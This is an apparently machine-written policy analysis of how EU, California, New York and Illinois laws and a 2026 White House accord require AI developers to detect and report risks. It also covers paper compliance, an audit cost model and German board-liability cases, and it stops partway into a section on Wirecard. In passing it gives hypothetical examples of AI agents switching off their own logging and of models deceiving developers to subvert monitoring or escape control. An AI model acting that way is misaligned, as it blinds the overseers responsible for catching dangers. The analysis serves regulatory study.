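# Making mandated internal risk detection at AI developers auditable and enforceable

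## What the law now requires AI developers to detect, and who can check

Internal risk detection means that an AI developer looks for dangers in its own models and conduct, and reports what it finds to people with the power to act on it. This work was long voluntary, but it is becoming a legal duty for the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act has bound developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and regulators gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in over 2027 and 2028. Each of these laws contains a detection duty, meaning a legal duty to run internal processes that find serious risks and escalate them.

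A company can easily meet such duties without changing anything it does, by holding every policy, record and sign-off that a rule requires. This is called paper compliance. An official who sees only the documents cannot tell that company from a diligent one, so it matters a lot who, besides the developer, can check what the company actually does.

### What detection consists of, and what it means to check it

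Developers do much of this detection work before release. Staff run model evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Developers also use their own models internally, often for code and research and often before the public gets them, so they need to log what the models do there and search the logs for problems. An incident log records what went wrong. A staff reporting channel lets employees raise concerns without going through a manager who doesn't want to hear them. Escalation brings any of these findings to someone who can delay a launch.

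Suppose a developer lets AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write code on its servers. A monitoring program reads the agents' logs and flags any session in which an agent tries to switch off its own logging. An engineer must review each flag within 24 hours and send the serious ones to the head of safety. Auditors call this an internal control, a procedure inside a company meant to prevent or catch a specified failure.

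Design effectiveness is whether the control would catch the failure if everyone carried it out as written. If agents also work on servers whose logs never reach the monitor, the design has a gap that the engineer can't close by being diligent. Operating effectiveness is whether, over a given period, people carried out the control and it worked. A well-designed monitor does little good if the engineer went on leave in May and three hundred flags sat unread until July.

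The share of problems a detection process flags depends on its coverage and its miss rate. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the process examines, and the miss rate is the share of real problems within that coverage that it fails to flag. If a monitor reads the logs of 80% of agent sessions and misses a quarter of the real problems in them, and if problems are spread evenly across sessions, it flags 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of all problems. Someone has to measure that figure, because a policy document will not contain it.

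A certification is a statement signed by an officer of the company, for example that engineers review all flags within 24 hours. An attestation is an independent auditor's opinion on that statement or on the control itself, given after examining it. In a procedural audit, the auditor checks that the required steps took place, such as whether each flag has a ticket, a time stamp and the engineer's initials. An engineer who closes every flag without reading it would pass. In a substantive audit, the auditor tests whether the process finds and reduces the risk, for instance by staging sessions in which an agent tries to switch off its logging, then counting how many reach the head of safety.

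### California

SB 53 applies most strictly to large frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. It addresses catastrophic risk, which the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

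The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which the developer states how it assesses and manages these risks. The developer must write, publish, implement and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, and several are in effect detection duties. The developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it identifies incidents, how it assesses the risk from its own internal use of its models (including the risk that a model circumvents oversight), and which governance practices ensure that these processes are carried out. SB 53 leaves the content to the developer. It prescribes no particular test and sets no miss rate at which a monitor counts as broken. But a developer that departs from its own framework faces a penalty, so its commitments are binding, which also makes it safer to publish vague commitments than precise ones.

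The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The act does not entitle the office to the full assessment or the logs.

Critical safety incidents go to the same office within 15 days of discovery, and an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury goes to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

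- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

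A model that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody may fit none of these. This gap matters for the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a developer whose monitoring finds no incidents has none to report.

SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Covered employees may also report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue over retaliation. If the employee shows that protected activity contributed to the alleged retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing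 evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its comparison of the four regimes that other employees have a more general protection when they report violations of law.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. An attorney general who already suspects a violation can use general investigative powers such as subpoenas, but SB 53 itself does not assign anyone to check whether developers comply.

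SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required annual third-party audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An earlier version of SB 53 also included them, but only from 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee justified by saying that an AI auditing industry needed time to develop. The enacted text does not require audits. In a later analysis, the California Legislature listed other ways the bill had been weakened: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and assessments of internally used models were no longer public.

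### New York

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The bill that first reached the governor set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

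Some of the remaining differences between New York's law and California's favor the regulator. New York's amending bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by postponing a formal finding. A developer also needs New York's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, while California requires only notice.

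The summaries and incident reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. This authority is broad enough to get more information from developers, but whether it would support a compulsory audit is untested, since the act has no audit provision. The act also has no whistleblower section.

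The office is also very new. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Developers pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, so its size need not depend on the state budget. The attorney general, Letitia James, is responsible for bringing penalty suits. In mid-November she announced an AI enforcement unit inside her Economic Justice Division (James, 2026, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*).

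### Illinois and its audit clause

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California had considered such a requirement but not adopted it. Most of SB 315 follows the text of California's law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

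The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, covers the framework, the transparency reports that accompany new models, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20, so on a plain reading the auditor need not examine either. The audit still covers incident detection indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must comply with its framework.

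The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for "such implementation". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes this phrase to mean implementation of the framework, which seems right because nothing else in the clause fits. The legislature did not define "internal controls".

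METR calls the result a procedural compliance audit because the statute does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. On this reading, an auditor reviewing the log monitor would check that the framework describes it, then sample the flags and confirm that an engineer signed off on each one within 24 hours. The auditor would also check that the developer ran the evaluations its framework calls for and published the required summaries on time.

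The law firm Cooley reads the audit more broadly, as part of a shift towards making companies show that their processes work as intended. An auditor with that mandate could check whether the monitor receives logs from every server where agents work, review a sample of closed flags again to test the engineer's judgment, and find out whether the head of safety has the authority to stop a launch. The auditor might even stage test sessions. Cooley overstates the scope in one respect by describing an audit of compliance with the whole act.

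METR is right about the models, but its argument does not settle the question of controls. An auditor can test whether a monitor catches what its designers meant it to catch without judging whether the model is safe. And if the assessment of internal controls only repeated the compliance check, the legislature would have had little reason to list it separately. SB 315 is better read as permitting an auditor to test both the design and the operating effectiveness of the controls a developer uses to carry out its framework, though it does not clearly require such tests. An auditor who interviewed the head of safety, described the reporting lines at length and ran no tests could argue that the result was a detailed assessment. The act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those developed around financial statements, and the act does not direct any agency to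 write standards for this audit.

Section 17 would let a developer comply with a designated federal regime instead of the Illinois act, provided that regime requires audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting on terms at least equivalent to Illinois's. This suggests that the drafters thought their own audit covered incident reporting. But Section 10 still defines the auditor's task, and a developer's lawyers will cite it to argue for a narrower audit.

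The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices and may restrict note-taking. It is unclear whether "materials" includes a running monitor or a model, so the auditor may not be entitled to the access that staged tests require. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

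Within 30 days, the developer must publish the redacted report with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Officials may request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redaction for trade secrets, security and public safety. Failing to have an audit performed is a violation. A bad result is not itself a violation, but it could be good evidence that the developer broke its own framework. Cooley warns clients that regulators may use audit reports to guide enforcement.

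### The European Union

The EU relies less on auditors and more on the regulator. The AI Act binds companies whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office can also exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

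According to METR, a signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework and, before it puts a model on the European market, a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to or safer than an existing one, and for its most capable models at least every six months after that. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five (even if nobody is hurt), a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The reports must analyze root causes, and the developer must update them at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.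 Signatories also commit not to retaliate against staff who take risk information to the authorities, and EU law protects employees whose contracts it governs.

The Code is backed by powers that none of the three state laws confers. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if needed, when the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can then call on the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and apply to misleading answers and refused access as well as to breaches of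 the underlying duties. But Article 92 is a power to test models, so the office would have to rely mainly on the documents it can demand to find out whether a developer's monitoring catches anything.

### The White House Accord and the question of preemption

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary White House Accord. Its four points include internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

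The companies' pledges gained deadlines in December. Each company has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges may still have some legal force, because state law bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that advertised an audit it had not commissioned could be breaking that law.

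Congress could displace the state laws, and some members have tried. At the end of September, Duball said Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. In November, New York was registering developers on the assumption that its law would take effect on schedule. The states have prepared for federal rules. California and New York can accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own incident reporting, and Illinois can accept them in place of its whole act, but only if they include an audit.

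| Duty | Who sees the evidence | Who may test it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency reports | The public, with redactions | Nobody named in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California: internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Nobody named; the office reviews incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
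| California: anonymous staff channel | Officers and directors, quarterly | Nobody named | No civil penalty listed; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027: framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | The public for the framework; the Department of Financial Services for the rest | Nobody named; the department may add reporting rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
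| Illinois, from 1 January 2027: transparency reports | The public, with redactions | The independent auditor, once audits begin in 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2028: framework and annual audit | The auditor in full; the public and the state with redactions | An independent auditor whom the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
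| Illinois, from 1 January 2027: incident reports within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Probably outside the audit; both offices review the reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: framework, model reports, incident reports | AI Office; the public sees summaries where necessary | AI Office, experts it appoints, and external evaluators whom the developer engages | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
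| White House Accord: safety team, controls, external auditor, board review | The auditor and a board committee | An auditor whom the company hires | None |

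## Theory: why a duty to look for risks can produce paper or silence

### Why regulators mandate a process

California's SB 53 and the laws modeled on it require developers to have a process for finding catastrophic risks, but leave most of its content to them. Regulators took the same approach to food and chemical plants decades ago. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave this approach its name and worked out when it makes sense.

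A regulator can intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work. A rule that requires a particular filter governs acting, and a limit on smokestack emissions governs output. Management-based regulation governs planning. It requires the company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, under most such rules, follow that plan.

An output limit works well when the regulator can measure the output cheaply. An equipment rule works well when companies resemble each other and their technology is stable. Meat processing met neither condition. Federal inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had shipped. Plants also differed too much for a single prescribed method. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture told each plant to identify its hazards and the points in production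 where it could eliminate or reduce them, set and monitor a limit for each point, and keep records.

Frontier AI fits this description. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a developer's yearly rate of them, and any technique a regulator required could be out of date within months. The case for mandating a process is therefore fairly strong. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that whatever prevents a regulator from measuring outcomes also tends to prevent it from recognizing good management.

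One account treats the company as making two decisions, first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. In the case it presents as most common, the company has too little reason of its own to do either, so the regulator has to enforce both. A regulator that can check only whether companies follow their plans will get plans that require little. SB 53 therefore gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks.

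Forcing a company to fix the hazards it finds can also discourage it from looking for them. Suppose a company's study of its own hazards has a 10% chance of showing it how to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a fix that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. The study now loses $100,000 on average, even before counting its own cost, so the company won't do it voluntarily. If the law requires the study anyway, the company has a reason to do it badly or omit the expensive finding. The hazards that only the company's own experts could spot are the easiest to omit.

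The early record in meat plants was mixed. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses. Yet Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common after the rules took effect, depending on the product. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the rules caused the drop, but it makes the plans harder to dismiss as mere paperwork.

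### How paper comes to count as compliance

Companies can end up going through the motions of compliance even when they aren't cynical. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened gradually in employment discrimination law. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without prescribing internal structures, so employers created their own antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Many of the offices had no real authority. As these structures spread, managers and lawyers, and eventually judges, came to treat having them as compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates end up defining what it requires.

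Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred from a structure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structure worked. Deference grew over time and was more common in cases that depended on the employer's intent, which no judge can observe, than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures relevant. So judges relied on the structures most when they had little other evidence, and an official who could read only a developer's framework would be in much the same position.

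Employers were also much more likely to win when the judge deferred, according to Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, so employer-friendly judges looking for a convenient reason can't be the whole explanation. Judges may still defer more readily when the employee's case is weak to begin with, which a statistical analysis of written opinions can't fully rule out.

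The law professor Kimberly Krawiec thinks the problem extends well beyond discrimination. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that the outward signs of such a program are easy to copy, while a court will struggle to determine whether it works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore get leniency with a program that changes nothing. Honest companies have to spend money on the same outward signs or risk looking negligent when something goes wrong. Krawiec accepts that most managers are probably sincere about compliance, but a legal test based on outward signs rewards companies whether or not their managers are sincere.

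Auditors have a similar weakness. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* that when an activity is hard to examine, auditors examine the system meant to control it, because systems leave records. Organizations then build systems that are easy to audit. Coglianese and Lazer describe something close to this at American fish processors, which the Food and Drug Administration could visit only once a year. The inspector would pick one product line, and about half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. An auditor in Illinois who has to decide whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework will also be drawn to whatever is easy to count, such as tickets and sign-offs.

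Christine Parker and other scholars of regulation reply that compliance measures adopted for show can become real practice if people outside the company keep up the pressure. A compliance office that exists for show still employs someone whose job is to ask questions, and a channel for staff concerns still produces written complaints that a prosecutor can later demand. Some of the research that Krieger and colleagues review supports this. Diversity training and networking programs did little for women and minorities, but agreements with a federal agency that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion increased the number of women and minority managers.

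This reply is a large concession, since outside pressure seems to produce most of the effect. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's later book, says it is still an open question when symbolic structures become effective. For AI, the practical question is whether anyone will apply the pressure. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash use the term meta-regulator for a government that directs companies to regulate themselves while keeping the power to judge how well they do it. The three American state laws are thorough in directing companies to regulate themselves, but California's names nobody to judge how well they do it.

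### What a company finds can be used against it

A company that doesn't want to deceive anyone may still prefer not to look for wrongdoing by its employees. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified the reason, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed it. They begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongs however careful it has been. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some employees, but it also raises them by making the government more likely to learn of the wrongs that still happen. The government can subpoena the company's own records, and prosecutors have built cases against securities firms partly on the firms' recordings of their traders' phone calls.

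In their example, a company that doesn't monitor has five wrongs a year, and the government catches each with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, it has three wrongs, but the government catches each with probability 1/2, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two wrongs but leaves the company worse off. A larger fine increases this loss, because the company expects to pay half a fine more when it monitors.

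Arlen and Kraakman propose basing liability on whether the company did its duty to monitor. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million and the fine is $2 million. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $2 million if it doesn't monitor and $4 million if it does. If the law instead excuses a company that monitors properly, the company pays only $1 million if it monitors and still pays $2 million if it doesn't, so it monitors. They would not excuse it completely, because a company that pays nothing for wrongs that still occur has too little reason to prevent them by other means. They prefer high penalties with a reduction for companies that monitor and report.

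A duty to monitor depends on courts being able to tell good monitoring from bad. Arlen and Kraakman think courts can judge equipment more easily than human effort. A judge can find out whether a tape recorder was installed, but not so easily whether anyone listened carefully to the tapes. Similarly, a judge could more easily check that an AI developer installed a log monitor than that an engineer read its flags carefully. Arlen and Kraakman still favor the duty, because even a badly specified one should produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. Krawiec, who lists them among the supporters of such schemes, expects companies to imitate monitoring instead. They disagree about how well an outsider can see inside a company, which probably differs from one control to another.

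The other possible remedy is a discount for self-reporting. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a government can get violators to report themselves without weakening deterrence if it sets the fine for reporting equal to the average fine a silent violator should expect. If the full fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine for reporting should be $200,000. Breaking the law still costs the same on average, and the government no longer has to investigate those who report. The less likely outsiders are to discover a violation, the larger the discount has to be.

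But the violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model already know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell note that in practice some people fail to report out of ignorance, such as a company that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A $200,000 fine makes confessing no worse than staying silent, but it gives a company no reason to spend money on finding out whether it has committed a violation.

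### When a real process beats a sham

A small model can put the audit problem and the self-detection problem together. A law requires a company to run a detection process. The company can run a real one at cost c, or a sham at cost k that looks right on paper and finds nothing. The rest of the notation is as follows:

- p is the chance that a violation occurs during the year, and d is the chance that the real process finds it.
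- q is the chance that outsiders discover a violation that the company has not found.
- F is the fine when outsiders discover a violation, and sF is the fine when the company finds it and reports it.
- B is what the company saves by finding a violation early, for example by stopping it before it damages the business.
- a is the chance of an audit, r is the chance that the audit passes a sham, and D is the penalty if it doesn't.

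Assume that a real process always passes the audit and that the company reports everything it finds. The expected costs are then:

Real process: c + p[dsF + (1 − d)qF − dB]

Sham: k + pqF + (1 − r)aD

Setting the first below the second and canceling what they share gives the condition under which the company prefers the real process:

**c − k < (1 − r)aD + pd(qF + B − sF)**

The left side is the extra cost of doing the job properly. The first term on the right is the audit penalty a company running a sham should expect. The second term is the value to the company of finding a violation, which may well be negative. Finding one spares the company the risk that outsiders discover it and saves B, but makes the fine sF certain.

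This example uses purely illustrative values of p = 0.1, d = 0.8, q = 0.2, s = 1 and B = 0, with an audit every year (a = 1). F and D are both $1 million, which is also the most that California can fine a developer for one violation. The second term is 0.08 × (0.2 − 1) × $1 million, or −$64,000. If the audit passes 90% of shams, as an audit that only counts sign-offs might, the first term is $100,000, and the company will spend at most $36,000 more on a real process than on a sham. If the audit passes only 20% of shams, which might require staged tests, the first term is $800,000 and the limit rises to $736,000. With no audit, the limit is −$64,000, so the company would choose the sham even if a real process cost no more.

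Lowering s, the share of the fine that a company pays for violations it finds itself, also helps:

| s | Most the company will spend extra, r = 0.9 | Most the company will spend extra, r = 0.2 | Expected fine per violation with a real process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36,000 | $736,000 | $840,000 |
| 0.5 | $76,000 | $776,000 | $440,000 |
| 0.2 | $100,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 0 | $116,000 | $816,000 | $40,000 |

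At s = 0.2, the discounted fine equals the fine that a silent company should expect, which is the rule Kaplow and Shavell recommend. The second term is then zero, so looking no longer raises the company's expected fines, but the audit still has to supply the whole incentive to look. Below 0.2, looking lowers expected fines, which starts to offset its expense. However, a lower s also weakens the incentive to prevent violations. As the last column shows, a company that pays nothing for the violations it finds expects a fine of only $40,000 per violation, so it has little reason to prevent them.

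In this example, a better audit raises the limit far more than a discount does. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.2 adds $700,000, while cutting s from 1 to 0 adds $80,000. That ranking depends on violations being rare. With s = 1 and the weak audit, once the chance of a violation passes about 16%, the company prefers the sham even when a real process costs nothing extra. The discount would matter much more to a developer that expects its monitor to find violations regularly. If s is above q and B is small, a higher d also makes the right side of the condition smaller, so the company would prefer the least sensitive detector that still passes the audit.

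B could outweigh everything else. If finding a problem early saved the company $50 million, perhaps by preventing the theft of an AI model, the limit would rise by $4 million and the fines would hardly matter. Developers probably need little legal pressure to look for such problems. The law matters more when the harm falls mainly on other people, because B may then be close to zero.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It holds p fixed, although a real process should deter some violations. If the process halved violations, the limit with s = 1 and the weak audit would rise from $36,000 to $78,000. The self-detection penalty would disappear only if the process prevented about three quarters of violations.

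The model also assumes that the company reports what it finds. A company that could hide its findings would have less reason to avoid looking, since its only risk would be that outsiders found out. Under the weak audit, it would spend up to $100,000 extra on a real process and then withhold the results. The state AI laws make it a violation not to report a critical safety incident, but to enforce this, officials would first have to learn that the developer knew of the incident.

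Audits in practice also fail some real processes. If an audit wrongly fails a share f of them, the first term shrinks to (1 − r − f)aD. An audit that fails 10% of shams and 10% of real processes gives a company no reason to prefer one over the other, however large the penalty. The auditor's error rates may also depend on the developer's choices, since an Illinois developer picks its own auditor and could look for one with a high r.

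Finally, the company in the model is a single decision-maker that weighs its own costs over a year. In a real company, the executive who saves money on the monitor may collect a bonus and leave before anyone discovers a violation, and the shareholders pay the fine. Many safety staff would run the real process even when skipping it would cost the company less, if the executives gave them the budget.

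## Court judgments on a board's duty to have an early-warning system

Germany wrote a detection duty into company law in 1998 and made auditors check it, so it has a long record of what such audits miss. The law, KonTraG, added section 91(2) to the Stock Corporation Act, which requires a company's management board to take suitable measures, and in particular to set up a monitoring system, to detect early any development that threatens the company's survival. German stock corporations also have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers, but the management board is responsible for the early-warning system.

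### What the auditor tests

For listed companies, section 317(4) of the Commercial Code makes the system part of the annual audit. The auditor must judge whether the board has taken the required measures in a suitable form and whether the monitoring system can work as intended. The auditors' institute, the IDW, set out how to do this in standard PS 340, issued in 2000 and revised in 2020. The auditor establishes which measures exist, judges whether they suit their purpose, and checks that staff carried them out, so in principle the audit covers both design and operating effectiveness.

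Much of the evidence consists of documents, such as a risk manual, an inventory of risks and a calculation of the losses the company could absorb. The audit firm BDO (2022) tells clients that a lack of documentation is itself a breach of section 91(2), which the auditor can record in the audit report. Major defects can lead the auditor to qualify or refuse the audit opinion. The detailed report goes to the supervisory board, not to the public.

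In practice the audit seems to be shallower. *Betriebswirtschaftliche Stellungnahme zu FISG und Risikomanagement*, by Berger and other German academics (2021), argues that auditors examine processes and organization but hardly look at the methods a company uses to estimate its risks. The methods matter because companies usually fail from several risks at once. Suppose a company with €100 million of equity faces three risks, each with a 10% chance of costing it €40 million. It could survive any two of them but not all three. If the risks are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If a recession would set off all of them together, it is 1 in 10. An inventory that lists each risk separately contains neither figure, and an auditor who only checks that the inventory is complete and up to date won't notice the omission.

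In a 2020 Deloitte survey that Berger cites, 41% of companies had no documented risk strategy, and 52% had no comprehensive way of calculating how much risk they could bear. Berger concludes that a large share of German companies don't comply with the law, while their auditors report no serious defects. This is a demanding reading of section 91(2), which doesn't mention simulations or any other technique, and a company could reasonably dispute that it needs them. But an auditor who never examines the company's method can't settle that dispute. The 2020 revision of PS 340 gave more weight to combining risks, though *Die Prüfung von Risikomanagementsystemen und die Defizite des IDW Prüfungsstandards 340* (2021) warns that auditors may still accept systems with serious flaws. An auditor at an AI developer could make the same mistake by confirming that staff ran every scheduled evaluation without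 asking whether those evaluations could reveal a dangerous capability.

### The Munich judgments

German courts have enforced the duty in two quite different ways. *Zur Anfechtbarkeit von Hauptversammlungsbeschlüssen* (Philippi, 2008) discusses an April 2007 ruling by the Munich regional court on a challenge to shareholder resolutions. The shareholders' meeting had formally approved the management board's conduct, as German companies do each year. The court annulled the approval, holding that the board had seriously breached section 91(2) by failing to document its early-warning system.

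Requiring documents is sensible as far as it goes, because without them nobody outside the company can check that a system exists, and the system may not last after the people who run it leave. The shareholders also didn't have to wait for a disaster before going to court. But the sanction was mild, because a vote of approval doesn't waive a German company's claims against its managers anyway, and the company could have cured the breach by writing a competent manual.

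The same court asked much more of a board in December 2013. Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* (2023) calls the judgment the most cited German decision on the subject. Siemens employees had paid bribes abroad, first from slush funds and later through sham consultancy contracts. Members of the management board had repeatedly heard about the bribery and weaknesses in the compliance system. When Siemens's supervisory board demanded damages from them in 2008, nine settled. Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the finance chief from 1998 to 2006, rejected a settlement of €4 million, and the court ordered him to pay €15 million.

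Fleischer (2014), in *Aktienrechtliche Compliance-Pflichten im Praxistest*, identifies three main failings from the judgment. Neubürger had not done enough to investigate the violations, stop them and discipline those responsible. He had also not kept himself informed. He commissioned checks in the summer of 2004 but asked about progress only in November, which the court considered too late. He should also have found out whether a common system lay behind the separate cases. Finally, the management board had never ordered a central register of consultancy contracts or reviewed those connected with Nigeria.

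The court rejected the excuses that a director would be likely to make. Siemens had delegated compliance to its divisions' boards, but the main board could not delegate its duty to supervise, and it had never clearly assigned responsibility among its own members. Neubürger argued that his colleagues had not accepted his proposals. The court held that he should then have raised objections with them and, if necessary, gone to the supervisory board.

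This comes much closer to testing whether detection works. A board that learns of several incidents has to look for what connects them, which no checklist of policies would reveal. Fleischer adds that German courts applying a separate law on corporate offences expect companies to make repeated, unannounced spot checks. Boards still have wide discretion over how they organize compliance, and the court demanded this much only because Siemens worked in countries with high corruption risks, had a US stock listing and had received many warnings.

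The court left open whether the legal basis was Section 91(2) or the general duty of careful management. Fleischer prefers the general duty because bribery rarely threatens a company's existence, and Siemens easily survived. An AI developer could also survive an accident that killed many people, so a duty to detect threats to the company's survival would not necessarily cover threats to the public.

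The damages also show that directors may bear little of a company's penalty. German authorities fined Siemens €596 million, but only €1.25 million was punishment. The rest took away the profits from the bribery, and many German scholars think a company cannot recover that part from its directors. Siemens instead claimed €12.85 million in fees for the law firm that investigated the affair and €2.15 million for a payment under a suspect contract in Nigeria. The parties later settled out of court, according to Mondaq's *Liability of managing directors for inadequate compliance organization*.

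### Wirecard and the 2021 reform

Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index, became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had given its accounts clean opinions for years. Journalists at the *Financial Times* had questioned the accounts long before the company's own early-warning system led to any public correction.

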